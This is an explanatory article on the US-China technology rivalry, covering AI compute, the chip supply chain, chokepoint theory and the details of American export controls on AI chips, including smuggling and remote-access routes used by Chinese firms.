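# The technology rivalry between the United States and China, and its link to the race toward AGI

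## What the United States and China are competing over

The United States and China are the world's two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each restricts what the other can buy, make or use. The United States mainly restricts AI chips and chipmaking machines, while China mainly restricts minerals, especially rare earths, which are metals used in magnets, lasers and polishing powders. The two countries also compete over space rockets and satellites. Much of this is an ordinary rivalry between large powers over industry and arms, but since about 2022 many American officials and AI companies have cited the prospect of artificial general intelligence to justify parts of it.

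### AGI, superintelligence and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, though definitions vary. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan describes systems that can do basically any cognitive task humans can. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, answers that no switch will flip on the day AGI arrives, and that one could argue a form of it exists already. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans, but since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI in general. This vagueness matters for policy because two governments that cannot agree on what counts as reaching the goal will also struggle to tell who is ahead.

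Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. This cycle repeats across trillions of text fragments, called tokens. Training and inference, which is running the finished model for users, both require chips.

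A common rule of thumb gives the size of the training bill:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100, the usual yardstick for AI chips, made by the American company Nvidia, can theoretically perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in practice. One H100 would need about 475 years to train the model, while 10,000 of them would need about 17 days. Inference, or running the trained model, takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. That is a tiny amount of compute for one answer, but it becomes enormous with hundreds of millions of users. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the world's total AI compute at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s.

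Better methods can make up for some missing hardware. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American limits. But algorithms spread through papers and code, and data is easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that governments can count, and very few companies can make the best ones.

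That is why some AI safety researchers proposed governing AI through its hardware, an approach called "compute governance." *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay that opposes the American controls, traces how the focus of this approach narrowed from misuse in general to China.

### How an AI chip is made

Making one chip can take more than 1,000 steps and 70 border crossings, according to *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. An Nvidia chip begins as a design in the United States. Engineers decide what the chip should do, draw up its logic, and lay out billions of transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the wires between them. The design software they depend on also comes almost entirely from American firms. Nvidia owns no factory for these chips, yet Edward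 Fishman, a specialist in economic warfare at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that it holds more than 85% of the AI chip market. In *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), he treats that share as effectively a monopoly.

The design then goes to Taiwan, where the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) turns it into silicon. The factory starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, often from Japan, and builds the chip on it layer by layer:

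1. A deposition tool adds a film of material.
2. Another tool coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light.
3. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist, and the light makes parts of it soluble.
4. An etching tool carves the pattern into the film below.
5. Other tools clean and flatten the surface for the next layer.

A chip may have dozens of layers, so this loop repeats many times, with inspection tools checking for errors along the way.

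Step 3 limits how small the features can be. The most advanced factories print their finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has less than a tenth the wavelength of the light used in older deep ultraviolet machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. heise online's *Lithography systems* gives a price of €170 million to €200 million for a standard machine and about €350 million for the newest type. American firms lead in several kinds of deposition, etching and inspection equipment, and Japanese firms are strong in others.

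The finished logic chip still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits right beside the processor, because ordinary memory cannot feed data to an AI chip fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin silicon layer with short, dense wiring, using a packaging process it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

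Packaging and memory have constrained AI chip production more than the better-known lithography machines. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, with memory taking over during 2025. By the end of that year, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up about two-thirds of component costs. Epoch AI separately estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM supply and capacity for CoWoS, an advanced packaging technology, in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Phones and laptops use most of the remaining logic production, so AI chip designers can outbid other customers for it. Memory and packaging have no such slack, so making more AI chips requires new capacity.

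The chips go from Taiwan into servers and then into data centres, where American companies dominate again. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Khan and colleagues estimated how much of the chain's value each step adds and where the firms that carry it out have their headquarters. Their figures date from 2019 and cover all chips, not just those for AI. In the table, "allies" means South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Europe combined.

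| Step | Share of total value | United States | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | 3% | under 1% |
| Reusable design blocks | 0.9% | 52% | 44% | 2% |
| Chip design | 29.8% | 47% | 45% | 5% |
| Factory tools | 14.9% | 44% | about 54% | 1% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 59% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | 54% | 14% |
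| Tools for assembly and testing | 2.4% | 23% | 62% | 9% |
| Whole chain | 100% | 39% | 53% | 6% |

A step's share of the supply chain's value is a poor measure of the leverage it gives. Design software accounts for only 1.5% of the value, but nobody can design an advanced chip without it. The US share in the fabrication row, 33%, also overstates the country's position because it includes Intel, which made chips to its own designs, and no American company ran a leading-edge factory for other firms' logic chips.

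Chinese minerals play a supporting role in this chain. Silicon is plentiful, but the precise motors in factory tools use rare-earth magnets, and cerium oxide, a rare-earth compound, is used for polishing. Gallium and germanium go into the power and optical parts that surround the processor in a data centre. Khan and colleagues counted raw materials among China's few clear strengths in the industry. That strength lies as much in processing as in mining. According to Fishman, China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths.

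### Chokepoints and weaponized interdependence

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that few suppliers control, so they can deny others access to it. The standard account of how states exploit chokepoints is *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). It starts from the shape of economic networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks or factories, and the ties between them. New members tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections, because that is where the customers, the savings and the knowledge are. So a few nodes become hubs, and most traffic runs through them. Companies built these hubs for profit, and most of the hubs are in the United States and other rich democracies.

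A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can see every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the idea as a bargaining advantage that an actor gains from its position in a network.

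To exploit a hub it holds, a state also needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international transfers, with the internet. The United States and its allies together could monitor SWIFT and expel banks from it. On the internet, the United States could oblige American companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut off.

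"Weaponized Interdependence" treats supply chains only in passing, and its theory fits chips a little awkwardly because the hubs lie in several countries. Washington therefore needs either the cooperation of allies or a legal basis for regulating foreign firms. It often has that legal basis because the firms rely on American technology. ASML's EUV light source, for example, comes from San Diego. Export licensing also provides a modest version of the panopticon, because applicants have to tell the government who is buying and for what purpose.

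Fishman counts a dependency as a chokepoint if one country has a near-monopoly, the target has no short-term substitutes, and the country can hurt the target far more than itself. Access to the American market fails the first test because the United States takes only about 13% of world imports, so a country that American tariffs shut out can still sell nearly everywhere else. Medical masks fail the second. China supplied about three-quarters of America's imported masks in early 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Canada sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and cannot easily redirect them, but heavy tariffs on Canada fail the third test because they would also raise American fuel and car prices.

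Advanced chips and refined rare earths do well on all three tests, though a seller always loses sales when it cuts off a customer. China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) puts China's share of revenue at 33% for 2025 and reports that the company expects about 20% in 2026.

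The deeper dispute is over how long such power lasts. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the theory of interdependence, expected lopsided networks to even out as new hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman argue against them that hubs reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term. Fishman adds that every use of a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to build alternatives. After the United States imposed financial sanctions on Russia in 2014, China launched its own payment system in 2015, more as insurance than as a rival to the dollar. A chokepoint can be very strong for several years and still weaken eventually, so these positions are fairly easy to reconcile. For chips and minerals, the argument is largely about how many years that will take.

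### Who decides, and how the fields connect

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most export controls on commercial technology. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote on which foreign organisations go on the Entity List. American firms need a licence to send controlled goods to organisations on that list. The Treasury leads the screening of foreign investment. Congress writes the underlying laws, and the president, with the National Security Council, can tighten or loosen policy.

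In China, the Communist Party leadership under Xi Jinping sets the direction, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, turns it into plans. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls, including those on minerals. The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology direct funding and industrial policy. Other governments also play a part. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, so American policy on lithography has always involved persuading the Dutch.

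Chips, minerals and space are one contest partly because they share suppliers. A satellite needs chips, rare-earth magnets for the wheels that turn it, and often solar cells built on germanium. All three fields also have military uses. Rockets share technology with missiles, satellites find targets and carry orders, gallium goes into military radar, and AI chips can sort surveillance images or model weapons. The importance of these military uses is disputed. The essay in The Cairo Review argues that the leading Chinese AI developers are civilian companies with little or no link to the armed forces. Retaliation also ties the fields together, because a government responds where it has leverage, which may be in a different field. By May 2025, according to The Cairo Review, China had responded to American technology controls with bans on critical minerals and rare earths.

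### From Made in China 2025 to the CHIPS Act

In May 2015 the State Council published Made in China 2025, a plan to move Chinese industry into advanced manufacturing. It covered ten sectors, including aerospace and information technology, such as chips. It called for domestic suppliers to provide 40% of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Chinese officials presented the plan as a way to catch up, but many in Washington saw it as a plan to push foreign companies out with state money. The State Council's 2017 AI plan added to their worry.

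The United States first showed what cutting off supplies could do to a Chinese technology company in April 2018, when the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. It relied on American chips and stopped its main operations within a month. The Trump administration lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and replace its leadership, but the episode gave the Chinese government a strong argument for self-sufficiency.

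Huawei, a much larger telecoms company with its own chip designers, was harder to stop. BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, which restricted its American suppliers, but TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan. In May 2020 BIS closed that gap with a version of the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. TSMC used American tools, so it stopped supplying Huawei that September. In December 2020 BIS also listed SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and said it would normally refuse licences for equipment used only to make the most advanced chips.

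In 2018, the Dutch government licensed the sale of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to a Chinese customer. American officials lobbied against the shipment, the Dutch let the licence lapse in 2019, and no EUV machine has gone to China since. ASML kept selling its older deep ultraviolet machines there. In 2023, the Dutch government announced its own limits on chipmaking machines, which The Independent's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand* describes as widely seen as part of the American policy.

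While it restricted China, the United States also tried to reduce its own dependence on Taiwan for the most sophisticated chips. The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Joe Biden signed in August 2022, put $52.7 billion into the domestic semiconductor industry. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), the law aims to make supply less vulnerable to shocks abroad and to strengthen American competitiveness and employment. Companies that take the manufacturing subsidies cannot substantially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years.

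American chip controls mostly named particular firms until October 2022, when BIS targeted the compute behind frontier AI in China as a whole. Jin and colleagues regard this change as the decisive one.

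## How American export controls on AI chips work

The October 2022 rule set the pattern for the controls that followed. BIS first classifies a chip by its performance. Whether the exporter needs a licence then depends on the destination or the buyer. If a licence is needed, BIS reviews the application under a policy that favours approval, favours denial, or leaves the decision to be made case by case. BIS can change any of these steps quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it issue rules without first inviting public comment.

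### From classification to decision

AI chips fall under an export control category called 3A090. Georgetown's CSET checked more than 100 chips against the October 2023 version of the category. Under that version, a chip's classification depends on its total performance, its performance per square millimetre, and whether its designer built or marketed it for data centres. A powerful data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 needs a full licence. The strongest gaming chips and some weaker data-centre chips need only an expedited one, which the exporter requests at least 25 days before shipping to China. Designers cannot avoid the controls by splitting a large chip into several small ones, because BIS adds up the performance of everything on a circuit board.

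The 2022 rule covered only shipments to China and Macau. In 2023 BIS added 43 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, partly because it feared that chips shipped there would be sent on to China. It also began to apply the controls based on where a buyer was headquartered, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid them by ordering chips for a subsidiary abroad.

BIS then applies a review policy. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses the licence unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant it. A presumption of approval works the other way round, and in a case-by-case review BIS starts with neither. CSET worked through these examples under the 2023 rule:

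| Sale | Licence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| H100 to a buyer in China | Full | Denial |
| H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia | Full | Denial |
| H100 to a subsidiary of the French firm OVHcloud in Saudi Arabia | Full | Approval |
| H100 to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany | Full | Case by case |
| RTX 4090 gaming chip to a buyer in China | Expedited | Unknown |
| RTX 4090 gaming chip to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam | None | Free to ship |

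By January 2026, BIS also had a presumption of denial for cases like the Tencent subsidiary in Germany.

### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits can often perform 600 trillion at 8 bits. Both give a TPP of 4,800, an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, BIS uses the highest value.

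Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in its data. BIS does not count this shortcut, and according to a footnote in an older datasheet, Nvidia (2024), speeds are half as high without it. The H100 therefore performs about 989 trillion operations a second, and its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 8-bit figure gives the same TPP.

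Nvidia's page for the H200 lists the same computing speeds as the H100, since the two chips differ only in memory. Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications* lists 4,500 trillion operations per second for the B200, a newer chip, and 989 trillion for the H200. Only the B200 figure appears to include sparsity, so the table below halves it.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP of 4,800 or more? | Under both 2026 limits (TPP 21,000; 6,500 GB/s)? |
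|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | about 5,000 | about 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Yes | No |

The A100 was Nvidia's leading data-centre chip before the H100, and it exceeds the 4,800 limit by only 4%.

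Since 2023 BIS has also used performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic in square millimetres. A data-centre chip needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. It needs an expedited licence if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density between 3.2 and 5.92. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers, but not old chips that need much more silicon to reach the same TPP.

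### Foreign-made chips and listed companies

In 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC. The rule covers a foreign-made product if it meets the two conditions in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

One condition concerns how a factory made the product. A product meets it if it is the direct result of certain American technology or software, or if the factory or any equipment essential to production is the result of such technology. This equipment includes testing equipment and can include a machine that a foreign company built with American know-how. Every leading chip factory uses such equipment, so in practice nearly all advanced chips meet the condition.

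The other condition concerns the product's destination or recipient, and BIS has written several versions for different targets. The advanced computing version covers chips above the performance limits when the exporter knows they are bound for a controlled destination. It does not cover an ordinary phone chip for a Chinese customer. The Entity List version covers chips for specified buyers almost regardless of performance, so the same phone chip needs a licence if the buyer is Huawei.

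The Entity List marks these buyers with footnotes. BIS first applied footnote 1 to Huawei. In 2022, it used the same method against Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, marking them with footnote 4, according to Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. In October 2023, it added 13 more entities involved in AI and chips, including the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the rules stopped chip factories worldwide from supplying listed companies.

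A company that is not on the list can still send a controlled design to TSMC, so BIS treats the design file itself as controlled technology if a Chinese company made it with American design software. The weak point is that a factory cannot easily work out a chip's TPP from its design file and, as CSET explains, relies mostly on what the customer reports. In 2023 BIS told factories to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025 it told them to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip, which put the burden of proof on companies that BIS can punish. A factory can overcome the presumption if BIS trusts the designer, or if the factory or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

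### How each limit produced a new chip

The October 2022 limits applied only to chips that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second, so a designer could comply by going below either threshold. Nvidia kept the computing power and slowed the links, which turned the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe the chips inside as basically identical to the originals, although the H800 also lost speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation than for AI. Slower links hamper training because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, but good engineering can reduce the slowdown, as DeepSeek showed with its H800s.

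In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added a threshold for performance density. Dropping the condition was enough to bring the A800 and H800 under the controls, because both chips were over the old limit of 4,800, though Export Compliance Daily reported officials as saying that the density threshold would cover them. The density threshold did more to stop Chinese companies from, in the agency's words, "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips."

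Nvidia responded within weeks with three chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The H20 was the most important, and Nvidia kept its specifications just under the rules' thresholds. Its TPP is about 2,370, against a threshold of 2,400. Its silicon is the same size as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9, against a threshold of 3.2. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, said Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

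The H20 also exposed a flaw in TPP as a measure. It has only 15% of the H100's TPP, yet SemiAnalysis calculated that it would run language models over 20% faster. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, so memory often limits speed more than arithmetic does. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, about 19% more than the H100. A limit on TPP alone therefore restrained training much more than inference.

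In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. Exporters now need a licence if the memory carries more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of its area. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that this generally blocks HBM2e and later generations but leaves the older HBM2 available. BIS aimed the control at Chinese chip designers, who could no longer freely buy modern memory to put beside their own processors. The control covers only memory sold separately, so it did not affect finished AI chips such as the H20, whose memory is already packaged with the processor.

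### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced a much broader system. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced AI chips to every country in the world and then softened the requirement by tier. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the tiers as follows:

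- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Companies with headquarters there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified how they would use them.
- **Tier 2** was most of the world. Each country had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which it could double by giving the American government certain assurances.
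- **Tier 3** was China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau. BIS would presume denial.

Applications to export chips to a Tier 2 country had a presumption of approval until the country used up its quota, after which BIS would refuse them. Small buyers could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 high-end chips, without a licence. Large cloud companies from Tier 1 could apply for blanket permission, but could place no more than 25% of their computing power in Tier 2 countries and no more than 7% in any one of them. American companies with this permission also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The rule also covered the weights, or parameters, of the most powerful closed AI models.

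The United States used this rule to try to decide where the world's large AI data centres would be built, a much broader aim than keeping chips out of China. The rule also capped chip exports to friendly countries such as India and Poland. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, in a new rule that also restricts data centres abroad that rent chips to Chinese companies, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

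### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip met every published limit. BIS can impose such a requirement by writing to a single company, so a chip designed to fit the rules can still be restricted later. The administration allowed sales again in August, after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from them.

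By then the Chinese government was no longer keen for Chinese companies to buy the chip. In September it banned them from buying Nvidia products, according to *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Both governments had now blocked the same chip within six months. ITIF reads the Chinese ban as proof that the Chinese government prefers domestic chips even when they are worse.

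In trade talks later that year, Trump refused to allow sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips designed for China. But in December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

### The rule of 15 January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that announcement into regulation. It moved licence applications for some chips for customers in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still need a licence, and BIS can still refuse it.

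To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and must already have been on sale in the United States. The memory limit addresses the gap that the H20 had exposed. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The limits are just above the MI325X's TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, starting with the B200, exceed both limits.

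The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The capacity requirement covers foundries such as TSMC's but does not mention high-bandwidth memory, which had become the scarcer input by 2025. BIS will find this requirement hard to check because it depends on what a factory would otherwise have made.

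A volume cap limits exports of each product to China and Macau to 50% of what the exporter has shipped to American users since the product's launch, measured in total TPP. The cap therefore rises with each American sale. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that Nvidia may have sold about 2 million H200s in the United States. On that figure, the cap would be about 1 million chips, 20 times the basic quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given a Tier 2 country.

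Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips and confirm their specifications. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal. The test guards against chips that are faster than declared, but it does not show who will use them.

BIS relies on customer checks. The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military or intelligence use and describe the customer's physical security. If the customer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The customer must have procedures to keep out banned users, and it needs permission from BIS to share models trained on the chips with users not listed in the application. Most of this information comes from the Chinese buyer. BIS promises to confirm it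 routinely but does not specify how.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, as does an H200 for a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must first pass through the United States, where the laboratory tests them and the government collects a separate 25% charge. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the charge as an import duty. That distinction probably matters because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

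Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate how the change affected the gap between the best Nvidia chip available in the United States, the B300, and the best one Nvidia could sell to China. Measured by TPP, the gap was 23.6 to 1 with the H20 and fell to 3.54 to 1 with the H200, the same gap the 2022 limits would have left. For each dollar spent, the American advantage fell from 5.16 to 2.57. These figures may still overstate the B300's advantage, because it reaches its highest TPP on 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. At 16 bits, the B200 is only about 2.3 times as fast as the H200.

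### Whether to sell or deny

Supporters of denying China advanced chips see them as the one input to AI that the United States can withhold. The Council on Foreign Relations calls export controls the only American policy capable of slowing China's progress in AI, and argues that approving H200 sales to China ended a policy of keeping the largest possible lead. It adds in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the computing power used for a leading training run has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. Training a leading model therefore takes enormous numbers of good chips, which Chinese factories cannot yet supply.

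*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, makes a similar case. It says the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20 and predicts that companies will use it for frontier training throughout 2026. It also says the chip exceeds the control thresholds almost tenfold. That is true of the 1,600 limit for dense chips, but the H200 is about 3.3 times the main limit of 4,800. Several Democratic senators also oppose the sales, and members of both parties criticised Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for promoting them before he resigned in November 2026.

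Supporters of selling chips to China argue that denial helps Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia must buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, and their money pays for that supplier's next chip. ITIF argues that the American ban was achieving exactly what the Chinese government wanted. According to Tom's Hardware, Trump administration officials reasoned that selling the H200 while holding back newer designs could slow China's move to its own chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken in July 2025 of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. That dependence would come largely from software, because developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving them to another company's chips takes time and money.

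An opinion article in the Washington Examiner that opposes the sales lists two more arguments for them: Nvidia keeps better chips for American customers, and Chinese chips are already as good as American ones, so the controls have failed. The second argument is hard to reconcile with the hope that sales will keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, because those companies would have little reason to stay with Nvidia if Chinese chips were as good. If Chinese chips are much worse or too scarce, American chips add a lot to what China can do.

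Del Sozzo and colleagues give evidence for both camps. They doubt that controls can preserve a technological lead for long, and point to Britain, which restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution but failed to stop rivals from acquiring it. They also judge the H200 only slightly more powerful than Huawei's best chip of the time, the Ascend 910C. But Huawei could make only a small fraction as many chips as Nvidia, so they accept that H200 sales could increase China's ability to build large models. Controls can therefore have a large effect over three years even if they eventually fail.

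The number of chips sold to China therefore matters more than whether sales are allowed at all. The Carnegie Endowment distinguishes between selling China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips and selling it several million. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China would probably buy more than 2 million in a year if nothing stopped it. That would equal about a tenth of the 20 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide. More computing power can also lead to better AI products, which bring in revenue to fund further research.

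The dependence argument assumes that Chinese companies will decide which chips to buy, but the Chinese government can decide for them, and the argument's supporters have not answered this objection well. The September 2025 ban showed that the government was willing to intervene. It can admit American chips where they are most useful and reserve the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. The H20 episode also gave it a reason to be wary of relying on American chips. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of the Chinese debate, finds that some commentators want H200s to speed up AI development, while others cite the H20 as proof that Washington can withdraw access at any time. Each American reversal strengthens the second group, and Chinese customers are less likely to become dependent on American chips if they expect to lose access to them.

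## How Chinese firms use American chips abroad

Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips at home have two main ways to use them. Intermediaries can smuggle the chips into China, or the companies can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, which is called remote access. Smuggling breaks American law, but before November 2026 companies and their lawyers understood the rules to generally allow renting.

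### Smuggling through intermediaries

In a typical scheme, a company outside China that can buy the chips legally orders servers, declares that they will stay in a country such as Malaysia, and then sends them on. These shipments are somewhat harder to notice because, in the normal supply chain, a chip made in Taiwan may cross several borders for testing and assembly before it reaches a data centre.

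C4ADS, an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, searched commercial records for this trade. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, C4ADS found Chinese research institutions buying restricted chips as part of larger equipment contracts, shipments passing through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia, and purchases through layers of shell companies. It traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips through third countries between 2022 and 2025. At about $30,000 each, the average price in one set of sales to research institutions, that would be only about 440 chips, but C4ADS didn't count chips that the documents left unnamed.

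Estimates of the whole trade are far larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 from indictments and investigative reporting alone. After allowing for undetected smuggling, it gives a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the compute China had. Only the low end of the range rests on reported cases, so the rest depends on how much smuggling went undetected.

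### Why renting was legal

American export rules cover goods, software and technology sent to a customer. When a company rents out computing power, the chips stay in its building. The customer uploads data and a program, and gets back answers or a trained model. BIS had told companies that this service fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale.

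A BIS rule issued in October 2023 and effective that November required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule left unclear whether a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant had bought its chips "for" that tenant. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies appeared free to rent chips they could not buy, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The AI Diffusion Rule would have closed this route, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

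The Carnegie Endowment suggests that allowing Chinese companies to rent chips let Washington see what they were doing, kept customers for American cloud services, and preserved the threat of restrictions for later use. An operator can also cut off access to a rented chip, which nobody can do with a smuggled one, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained. The visibility argument is weaker for Southeast Asia. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres there to American ones because Washington can collect less intelligence abroad.

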